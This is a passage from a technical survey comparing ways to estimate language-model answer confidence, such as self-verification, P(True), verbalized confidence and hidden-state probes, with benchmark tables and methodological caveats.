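| ARC | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.279 | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.278 | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.439 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.468 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.265 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.503 |
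| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.401 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.524 | 0.578 |

On ARC, self-verification raised AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37 for the gain. Phi-2 and the smaller Qwen model gained about 0.21 each. Self-verification worked much better for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one, although averaged likelihood worked equally badly for both. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the DeepSeek model is even larger and its self-verification was no better than chance. DeepSeek and TinyLlama each chose the right option only 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

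The gain on ARC may come partly from the choice of baseline. The baseline, averaged likelihood, was close to chance for every model on ARC and was also used to select the answers. Some errors may therefore come from the averaging rule rather than from gaps in what the model has learned, and the same model should be able to reject those errors easily.

On TruthfulQA, only Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly, from 0.593 to 0.667. The smaller Qwen model did slightly better than averaged likelihood with one opening sentence and clearly worse with the other. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means a wrong answer outscored a right one in about 64% of pairs. Reversing its scores would give 0.637, better than either likelihood score. But an operator would need labelled answers to discover this, and on ARC the same reversal would make the scores slightly worse than chance.

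The difference between the two tests is sharper under a strict error limit. If at most 10% of the accepted answers may be wrong, self-verification lets Qwen2.5-7B answer 46% of the ARC questions, compared with 1% for averaged likelihood and 33% for summed likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures are 0.3%, 0.4% and 12%. The higher AUROC on TruthfulQA did not help at this limit because some wrong answers scored near the very top.

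Because summed likelihood selects its own answers, its AUROC is not directly comparable with that of self-verification. AURC (lower is better) is fairer for someone choosing between two complete systems, because it also improves when a system selects better answers. The two methods had similar AURC for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC (0.143 for self-verification, 0.154 for summed likelihood). Summed likelihood did better for Phi-2 on ARC (0.233 against 0.275) and for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA (0.266 against 0.371). Phalod did not test self-verification on the answers that summed likelihood selects. That combination might have worked better than either system.

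Self-verification improved ranking but not calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, ECE was 0.166 with averaged likelihood and 0.239 with self-verification. For TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.040 to 0.591. TinyLlama's accuracy was 27%, so an error that large suggests that it put a high probability on "True" for nearly every answer.

### Confidence written as text

Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model generates as text, either beside its answer or in a later reply. A program converts phrases into scores. P(True) is a probability that the operator reads before the model writes its verdict. Under greedy decoding, a model will write "True" whether its P(True) is 0.55 or 0.99, so the text doesn't show the difference.

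The literature does not always distinguish P(True) from verbalized confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report a "P(True)" for two commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They had no access to logits, so their figure is verbalized confidence, a number that the model wrote in a second reply.

On 99 trivia questions, confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Confidence stated in a second reply had an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Claude. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so these figures can't show whether it is better to ask for confidence with the answer or afterwards. DeepSeek's confidence in the second reply was also too low, averaging 0.776 when 91% of its answers were correct. For both models, rewording the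 request moved some scores across a threshold of 0.8.

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports a larger gap on questions about tables. P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 on three models, where 0.5 is chance level. For Google's Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, while verbalized confidence scored 0.812. The format can therefore determine whether a model's confidence is useful.

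### Reading the verdict from several layers

P(True) uses only the final layer's output. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, propose a method called EAGLE that also uses the layers just before it. The prompt shows the model its answer and asks for a rating from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 9 (very likely correct). At the position where the rating would come next, EAGLE takes the hidden state from each of the last few layers and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the final one. It averages the resulting logits across the layers, applies softmax to the ten digits alone, and computes the expected rating:

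$$C=\sum_{s=0}^{9}w_s\,s$$

where $w_s$ is the probability of digit $s$. If the digits 9, 8 and 2 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected rating is 7.3, or 0.81 after division by 9. A model that wrote its most probable rating would have written 9.

Xiao and colleagues tested four chat models on trivia, school mathematics and a broad multiple-choice exam. These are the averages over the three:

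| Model | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, EAGLE | ECE, P(True) | ECE, EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.605 | 0.616 | 0.288 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.572 | 0.641 | 0.150 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.217 | 0.140 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.648 | 0.146 | 0.062 |

EAGLE improved calibration in all four models. Its AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher in the two small models and 0.07 to 0.10 higher in the two large ones. The calibration gain depended on combining its two steps, averaging across layers and taking the expected rating. For Llama-3-8B on trivia, taking the most probable digit from the final layer gave an ECE of 0.279. Taking the expected rating instead lowered the ECE to 0.188, while averaging layers alone left it nearly unchanged at 0.283. Using both steps lowered it to 0.017.

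Xiao and colleagues tuned their settings on labelled questions of the same kinds as the test questions, but they did not compare EAGLE with a version of P(True) rescaled on those labels. Such rescaling might account for part of EAGLE's calibration gain, but not for its better ranking in the large models.

The form of the request also affected the results. On school mathematics, Llama-3-8B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.683 on a scale from 0 to 9, and 0.610 when the only options were 0 and 1. On trivia, asking the model to explain itself before rating its answer lowered AUROC from 0.615 to 0.575.

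Differences between laboratories can be larger than any of these. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.606 for P(True) and 0.615 for EAGLE. *Shaking to Reveal* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.771 for P(True) with the same model and dataset. The two teams may have prompted the model, produced the answers or graded them differently, and one of these choices evidently affected the AUROC far more than switching from P(True) to EAGLE did.

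### Whether judging is easier than answering

The argument for self-verification is that a model can often recognize a right answer it could not reliably produce. According to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), this happens with reasoning problems because solving one requires searching for a chain of steps that leads to the goal, while checking a solution only requires testing the steps already there.

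In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and their judgments were compared with human marking. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have correctly rejected some wrong steps. However, if most steps are wrong, a model that rejects all of them also scores above its solving rate, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a model can tell right steps from wrong ones.

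Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by giving equal weight to accepting true statements and rejecting false ones. They invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. They then asked each model either to name the cure or to say whether a given name was the cure. All eight models learned to verify a fact earlier in training than they learned to produce it. The ability to verify also declined less when training continued on unrelated facts. One plausible reason is that a model can verify a fact by choosing between two tokens, but has to generate a whole sequence from the full vocabulary to produce it.

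These results apply less directly to a model's own errors, because Davidson and colleagues mainly tested candidates from outside the model. In self-verification, the wrong answers are the ones the model itself found most probable, so they are likely to be harder for it to reject. Kadavath and colleagues found a sign of this when they had models of different sizes judge one another's answers. Answers from smaller models were always easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model judged them. Larger models were still better judges, even of their own answers.

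A model also has less to check a factual answer against. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that the research showing verification to be easier compares solving a problem with checking a solution against a given standard. A model can check arithmetic by redoing it, but for a date or a name it has only the same memory that produced the answer. That memory can contain contradictions. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted both answers as true.

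Self-checking can miss an error when the model holds the same misconception while answering and checking. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its 20 errors consist of 12 guesses and 8 misconceptions. When it checks itself, it scores the correct answers and the misconceptions at 0.9 and the guesses at 0.4. The AUROC is 0.80, and accepting only answers that score above 0.5 cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to 9%. But no threshold can remove the remaining errors without also rejecting every correct answer.

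Experimental results only partly support this objection. Luo, Fang and colleagues formally state the underlying assumption that, for a given question, the model puts more probability on "True" after a true answer than after a false one. In their tests, Llama-3-8B's self-verification did well on trivia (0.771) and was close to chance on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA (0.532), as the objection predicts. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.590 on trivia and 0.512 on TruthfulQA, and did nearly as badly on two reading datasets, so misconceptions can't be the whole explanation. Phalod measured 0.667 for the same Qwen model on TruthfulQA when it judged multiple-choice options instead of its own free text.

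A model can also report less confidence in a wrong answer that it gives every time. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all repeated the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors, so agreement could not detect them. The confidence DeepSeek reported in its second reply had an AUROC of 0.920, which means that about 65 of the 810 pairs of right and wrong answers were in the wrong order, counting ties as half. Even if all 65 involved those four errors, each error would on average have ranked above only about 16 of the 90 correct answers. Four errors are too few for a general conclusion.

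## Probes that read confidence from hidden states

Self-verification uses a model's response to a prompt about its own answer, whereas a probe reads the hidden states directly. If hidden states differ systematically between right and wrong answers, a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn the difference, even if nothing in the model's text shows it.

### Building a probe

The researcher first picks a layer and a token, for example layer 16 and the last token of the answer. They run the model on a few thousand questions, save the hidden state at that spot each time, and label each answer correct or incorrect. Then they fit a logistic regression, which multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

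$$\hat p(\text{correct})=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.1, with weights of 1.5 and −2 and a constant of −0.3, the total would be 0.7 and the probability 0.67. In Llama-3.1-8B a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters. With $y_i=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

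$$-\sum_i\left[y_i\log\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\right]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the right labels. The second part penalizes large weights, because a regression with thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples can fit coincidences in the training data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, raised the mean AUROC of their probes on instruction-tuned models from 0.935 to 0.957 just by strengthening the penalty.

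The best layer usually lies between the early layers and the last one. Lee and colleagues got their best results from layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Mistral-7B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that the best layer in three Qwen3 models was typically 7 to 11 layers before the end. Trying every layer and reporting the best test score would overstate the result, so Mrykhin and Malykh chose the layer using 1,000 validation questions kept separate from the training and test data. Lee and colleagues instead ranked the layers within the training data and averaged the predictions of probes on the top five. This gave an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer chosen with hindsight and 0.918 for the last layer. The middle layer reached 0.941, so using it without a search loses little.

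A probe must be tested on questions it was not trained on. When a dataset has several answers per question, splitting it by answer can put the same question in both the training and test sets. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Confidence Manifold* by keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split.

### P(IK): reading before the answer

Four designs show how much a probe's input and training target can vary. P(IK) comes from the same study as P(True). Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) in 2023, and Kossen, Han and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues introduced CCPS in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025).

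| Design | Input | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | Hidden state at the last token of the question | Whether sampled answers to the question are correct |
| SAPLMA | Hidden state at the last token of a statement or answer | Whether the statement is true |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden state from a single run | Semantic entropy of sampled answers |
| CCPS | Final hidden state of each answer token, before and after small nudges | Whether the answer is correct |

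To make labels for P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. A question with 20 correct answers went into the training set 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know", which trains the classifier to predict a probability of two thirds. They attached the classifier to the last token of the question and trained the whole model with it. This training changed the hidden states too, so the original P(IK) is more than a probe. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the lighter version, a single linear layer on a frozen model.

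The 52-billion-parameter model's classifier, trained only on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on short programs, 0.624 on school mathematics and 0.606 on missing words in a passage. Adding arithmetic, programs and missing words to the training set raised the score on missing words to 0.853. The score on school mathematics, which was in neither training set, rose to 0.752.

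P(IK) responds to the context as well as to the question. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the training questions had come without articles. Hints for school mathematics problems also raised P(IK), even when they were misleading, though good hints raised it more.

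Kadavath and colleagues tested how much of P(IK) was only a measure of question difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to each model, but it shifts the average by only about six percentage points. The researchers also trained each model to predict which questions the other could answer. For B's correct answers, the AUROC was 0.872 when they trained B to make the predictions and 0.846 when they trained A. For A's correct answers, it made no difference which model they trained. Most of the AUROC therefore seems to come from question difficulty, which either model can estimate.

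### SAPLMA: reading at the answer

Azaria and Mitchell collected true and false statements on six topics. They fed each statement into a model and gave the model's hidden state to a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they tried hidden states from five layers between the 16th and the 32nd in two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained the network on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject.

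The model had not written these statements, so SAPLMA learns to recognize true sentences rather than the model's own correct answers. To get a confidence signal, an engineer has to apply SAPLMA to the model's answers or retrain it on them. Either way, the score can differ between two answers to the same question, unlike P(IK).

### Semantic entropy probes: predicting disagreement

A semantic entropy probe needs repeated sampling only during training. The researcher computes the semantic entropy of each training question once, then trains the probe to predict it from a hidden state. After that, a new question takes only one run of the model. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, which is the main practical advantage over the other three designs.

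But semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, so a probe trained to predict it learns to assign those questions low uncertainty. Cho and colleagues make this objection, and report that probes trained on entropy-based labels failed to separate right from wrong answers in their tests. Lee and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.921 under the name SEP, but this comes from a test on prewritten right and wrong answers, and they note that this setting rules out a direct comparison with the original semantic entropy probes.

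### CCPS: testing how firmly the model holds a token

CCPS rests on the hypothesis that hidden states behind a confident answer are harder to disturb. For each token $t$ of an answer that the model has already written, Khanmohammadi and colleagues take the final hidden state $H_0$ and compute the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest. They then move the hidden state along it in five equal steps:

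$$d=\frac{\nabla_{H_0}\left[-\log p(t\mid H_0)\right]}{\left\lVert\nabla_{H_0}\left[-\log p(t\mid H_0)\right]\right\rVert},\qquad H_s=H_0+\epsilon_s d,\qquad \epsilon_s=4,\,8,\,12,\,16,\,20$$

Multiplying the moved state by the unembedding matrix after each step shows what the model would now predict, without rerunning any of the earlier layers.

They call the nudges adversarial because each one works against the token the model chose, but they say the procedure is a measurement, not an attack. The input and the answer stay the same, and the operator discards the moved states after reading the probabilities. An attacker, by contrast, changes the input to make the score wrong.

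To see what the nudges measure, suppose a model has only two tokens, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A hidden state of (2, 1) gives them logits of 2 and 1, and the first token loses its lead after a nudge of length 0.71. If the hidden state is (4, 1), the nudge must have length 2.12. With two tokens, this length is the difference between the logits divided by a constant, so it gives no information beyond the margin. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the length also depends on which other tokens gain probability along the way.

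Each token yields 75 numbers. They include its original probability and entropy, the nudge length at which another token becomes the most probable, and summaries of how the probabilities change over the five steps. A small network learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, the network has 9,542 parameters.

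Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained it on 16 question sets and tested it on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The table gives its mean AUROC over subjects, next to those of the two strongest earlier methods, LitCab and calibration tuning. LitCab uses an added trained layer to adjust the logits before computing a likelihood, and calibration tuning trains the model itself to evaluate its answers.

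| Model | Multiple choice: CCPS | Multiple choice: LitCab | Written answers: CCPS | Written answers: calibration tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.693 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.816 | 0.653 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.833 | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.828 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.563 |

CCPS clearly led on multiple choice for three of the four models, but its results on written answers were mixed. Its calibration was more consistent. On multiple choice, its ECE was between 0.058 and 0.065, while LitCab's was above 0.43 for both Qwen models.

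The comparison with other probes is less informative. On multiple-choice MMLU, every version of SAPLMA scored close to chance, between 0.493 and 0.506, and P(IK) scored about 0.50 on three models and 0.56 on Mistral. The SAPLMA classifiers' accuracy also nearly equalled the share of questions that the language model got right, as happens when a classifier labels almost every answer correct. The change from training questions to MMLU may explain part of this, but CCPS faced the same change. The shared training settings may also have suited these probes poorly, so the results are weak evidence that hidden states contain useful information only when perturbed.

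It is also unclear how much the nudging contributes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues analysed which of the 75 numbers most influenced the classifier's predictions. The entropy of the original distribution was consistently important, as were the margin after nudging and the nudge length needed to change the token. The analysis doesn't show how well the classifier would have done with entropy and margin alone.

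### The signal is mostly a difference between two averages

Researchers have proposed increasingly elaborate probes, but two 2026 studies suggest that the structure these probes look for is simple. Lee and colleagues measured how much of a probe's success depends on the direction $\delta=\mu_c-\mu_i$, where $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state of the correct answers and $\mu_i$ is the average for the incorrect ones. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, one of misconceptions and two of dialogues.

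| What the classifier receives | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along $\delta$ only | 0.834 |
| Position along $\delta$ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Whole hidden state, no penalty on weights | 0.928 |
| Whole hidden state, strong penalty on weights | 0.952 |
| Hidden state with $\delta$ removed | 0.499 |

Removing one direction destroys the signal even though that direction alone gives only 0.834. The other directions may be uninformative by themselves but can still improve the score by correcting for variation that has nothing to do with correctness. For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The second contains only the same noise. The first coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and the second alone is at chance, but subtracting the second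 from the first cancels the noise and gives an AUROC of 1.

The example also makes the fall to 0.499 less surprising. Once $\delta$ is gone, the two groups have the same average, so any weighted sum of the remaining numbers has the same average in both. A linear probe can then barely separate the groups, even if they differ in spread or shape. A neural network on the full hidden states gives stronger evidence that the signal is simple, because it came within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset. None of the 12 more complicated designs that Lee and colleagues built did better than logistic regression either.

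Cho and colleagues reached a similar result on TruthfulQA with 11 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probes had AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97. They then reduced each hidden state to the few directions that varied most closely with the labels. Every model did best with two to eight directions. GPT-2's score fell from 0.758 to 0.621 with 32 directions, since most of the extra ones added only noise.

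In the reduced space, they could replace the trained probe with a comparison of two distances:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

A simple rule bases confidence on whether an answer's hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones. An answer at distance 3 from the correct average and 4 from the incorrect average gets a confidence of 0.73. This rule came within 0.02 of the trained probe's AUROC, and it needs few labels. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the AUROC from the full dataset.

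In both studies, the averages carry most of the signal and the surrounding directions add a useful remainder. Lee and colleagues lost 0.118 by using $\delta$ alone. The studies seem to disagree about whether the averages are enough because Cho and colleagues had already used the labels to choose the directions. In the original hidden states, their difference of averages scored 0.72 to 0.91, and choosing directions first added 0.057 on average.

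This simplicity helps attackers as well as engineers, because a linear probe reduces the hidden state to one number, its position along $w$. Any change to the input that moves this number changes the confidence, whatever else it does. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.1 requires reducing $w^\top h+b$ by 4.4. Lee and colleagues also warn of the converse, in which a prompt leads the model to a false answer without changing the hidden state's position along $w$.

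### Why paired examples flatter a probe

The figure of 0.952 comes from a paired design. The researcher feeds the model correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, rather than answers the model produced, and saves the hidden state for each one. This design helps on TruthfulQA, where every question has answers of both kinds, because a probe can't raise its score by recognizing hard questions.

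But the wrong answers did not come from the model, and its own mistakes are likely to be harder to recognize. The wrong answers may also share patterns of style or content left by whoever wrote them, which a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can learn. Lee and colleagues ruled out the most obvious pattern, answer length. Length alone had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, and correcting for it changed the probe's result by at most 0.003. They acknowledge that they cannot exclude other patterns without testing on text that the model generates.

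Lee and colleagues ran one small test of that kind. On TruthfulQA, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.943 on paired answers. They then applied the direction $\delta$ from the paired answers to 817 answers that the model had written itself, 447 of them correct. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The corresponding direction in the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to $\delta$, with a cosine of −0.095, where 1 would mean the same direction.

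A probe trained on the model's own answers can still find a signal of correctness. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on answers from three Qwen3 models to trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. The AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.73. The models and questions differ from those of Lee and colleagues, so pairing doesn't account for the whole gap. Mrykhin and Malykh also used a weaker penalty on the weights, which may have lowered their AUROCs. Training a few extra input vectors along with the probe raised the AUROC for Qwen3-32B on trivia from 0.755 to 0.868. Results from the model's own answers are more realistic for a gate, which receives only answers that the model has written.

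### What a high AUROC leaves open

A probe can succeed by finding information that has no influence on what the model writes. Researchers can test for influence by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% at the strongest setting one way and 52% at the strongest setting the other way. Adding random directions instead changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Five more models behaved similarly, so the probe's direction has some effect on answers, although most of the errors remained.

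Their other interventions support narrower claims. Removing the direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance in five models, which shows that the probe depends on that direction, but not that the model does. Distributed alignment search swaps a few dimensions between a correct and an incorrect example to find the smallest set that flips the predicted correctness. It worked best with one to five dimensions. This method also measures a change in predicted correctness, not in the text of an answer.

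Even a direction that influences answers may track something that only correlates with truth, such as how familiar a statement sounds. Negation helps distinguish truth from familiarity, since adding "not" to a true sentence makes it false but leaves most of its words in place. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that SAPLMA's training data contained only affirmative statements, and that linear classifiers trained this way fail on negated ones. Classifiers trained on both kinds did carry over to new topics. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that truth signals depend on superficial resemblance, which rewording can remove. A probe may also do no better than a simple classifier that reads only the text.

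A broader test is to try a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on. In the study by Cho and colleagues, probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. On HaluEval, a collection of fabricated answers, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank the fabrications above the correct answers. A new probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 on that dataset, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one. Mrykhin and Malykh found similarly poor transfer in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. A linear probe trained on two of their three datasets had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57 on the third.

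Cho and colleagues conclude that each dataset has a correctness signal with its own direction. Lee and colleagues, whose directions were also nearly perpendicular across datasets, suggest that different kinds of error leave different traces. The results would fit equally well if each probe had learned how one dataset's wrong answers tend to look. Training on several datasets at once should weaken such dataset-specific cues, and for the five models with at least a billion parameters, it raised the average AUROC on datasets left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. They were smaller than the others and had no instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

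Probes also work on answers from other models, which complicates the idea that they measure a model's confidence in itself. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a probe for each of several models on that model's own trivia answers, then applied it to the other models' answers. Each probe generally did best on its own model's answers. But the probe on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, typically outperformed the other probes, whichever model had written the answers. The larger model's knowledge of the subject evidently mattered more than access to the hidden states of the model that gave the answer.

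## How the signals compare on ordinary questions

AUROC depends on the questions, the model and the grading as well as on the signal, so a fair comparison requires computing every signal on the same answers. Even then, a probe has an advantage because it is trained on labelled examples, while the other signals usually are not.

### An early comparison

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared five kinds of signal on eight open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. One test used true statements built from Wikipedia facts and false versions made by swapping in another item of the same type, such as China for France as Victor Hugo's birthplace. The other test used each signal to predict, from a PopQA question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

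The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rather than AUROC. Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the gate accepts. Chance level for AUPRC is the share of correct items in the data, which was 0.5 for the statements and between 0.11 and 0.27 for the questions, depending on the model.

The trained probe, a small neural network applied to layer 24, did best in both tests. On statements, it beat the average token likelihood by about 0.3, and only the stated confidence of one instruction-tuned Mistral model came close. On questions, most untrained signals were near or below chance.

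Some of this gap comes from the design. Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge that their probe for statements had an advantage because it was trained on 54,000 labelled examples built in the same way as the test items. On the questions, their likelihood score was the probability of the question's tokens, so the test doesn't show how a probe compares with the likelihood of an answer. Their agreement score also did badly on PopQA, whereas Gabriel and Wang later measured AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 for agreement on the same dataset. Gabriel and Wang used newer models and compared the samples with the model's main answer instead of averaging over all pairs of samples.

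The probe also performed worse on new data. When Mahaut and colleagues applied the probe trained on the Wikipedia facts to true and false statements made from PopQA, its AUPRC fell by 0.15 to 0.31, leaving it between 0.59 and 0.81.

Rewording the statements changed individual scores much more than overall results. Mahaut and colleagues wrote roughly eight paraphrases of each input, and each method's AUPRC stayed about the same across sets of paraphrases. The probe's score barely moved for many facts, but for others it had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 across paraphrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that about half the paraphrases scored near 0 and half near 1. Stable overall results are therefore little help when a gate scores each question in only one wording.

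### Sixteen detectors on shared answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader comparison, covering 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four main models. All detectors scored the same stored answers, and the sampling methods used the same five extra samples per question. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, and Li and colleagues excluded the abstentions. The table shows the mean AUROC of six detectors over the question-answering datasets.

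| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Whether samples support the answer | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-verification | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

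The probe scored highest of these six for every model, but it beat self-verification by only 0.001 on Qwen3-14B. Perplexity beat self-verification on both Llama models and lost to it by 0.07 to 0.10 on both Qwen models. The ranking of likelihood and self-verification, which Phalod had found to vary by test, varied by model here.

The best signal differed on other tasks. On tool calls, SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93, well above self-verification at 0.60 to 0.79. On multilingual reading questions with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity scored 0.791 and SAPLMA 0.680, while self-verification was close to chance at 0.522. Self-verification beat SAPLMA on mathematics for both Qwen models.

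Semantic entropy did much worse here than in its inventors' studies. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and averaged over multiple-choice and reading questions as well as trivia. *The Illusion of Progress* used ten samples and got 0.832 for semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA alone. The low figures in the table are therefore weak evidence against semantic entropy on short factual questions.

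Signals drawn from hidden states vary in quality. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND, which trains a classifier on hidden states without human labels, had an average AUROC of 0.755 over all tasks. CCS, which looks for a truth direction in pairs of contrasting statements, averaged 0.567. Cho and colleagues tried simpler features that also need no labels, such as the length of the hidden-state vector and its distance from its neighbours. These scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on three models, compared with 0.76 to 0.89 for the best trained probes.

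### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

The averages in such comparisons don't show which errors each signal catches. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) examines errors that agreement between samples cannot catch because every sample repeats them. The questions are about company filings and come from two datasets. FinQA has about 6,100 usable questions that need several steps of arithmetic, and TAT-QA has 1,138 shorter ones. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each read an excerpt from a filing, reasoned in writing and gave a number.

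Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the main answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, 23% of Qwen3-8B's confident answers were wrong, as were 19% of Gemma-2-9B's and 15% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

His probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states two thirds of the way up the model, averaged over the answer's tokens. He compared it with three likelihood scores, P(True), and a classifier trained to combine those four. He also trained a probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table gives AUROCs on FinQA.

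| Answers | Model | Best single output signal | Trained combination | Probe before answering | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight samples agree | Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| All eight samples agree | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| All eight samples agree | Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| Some samples differ | Qwen3-8B | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.722 |
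| Some samples differ | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.680 | 0.711 | 0.640 | 0.730 |
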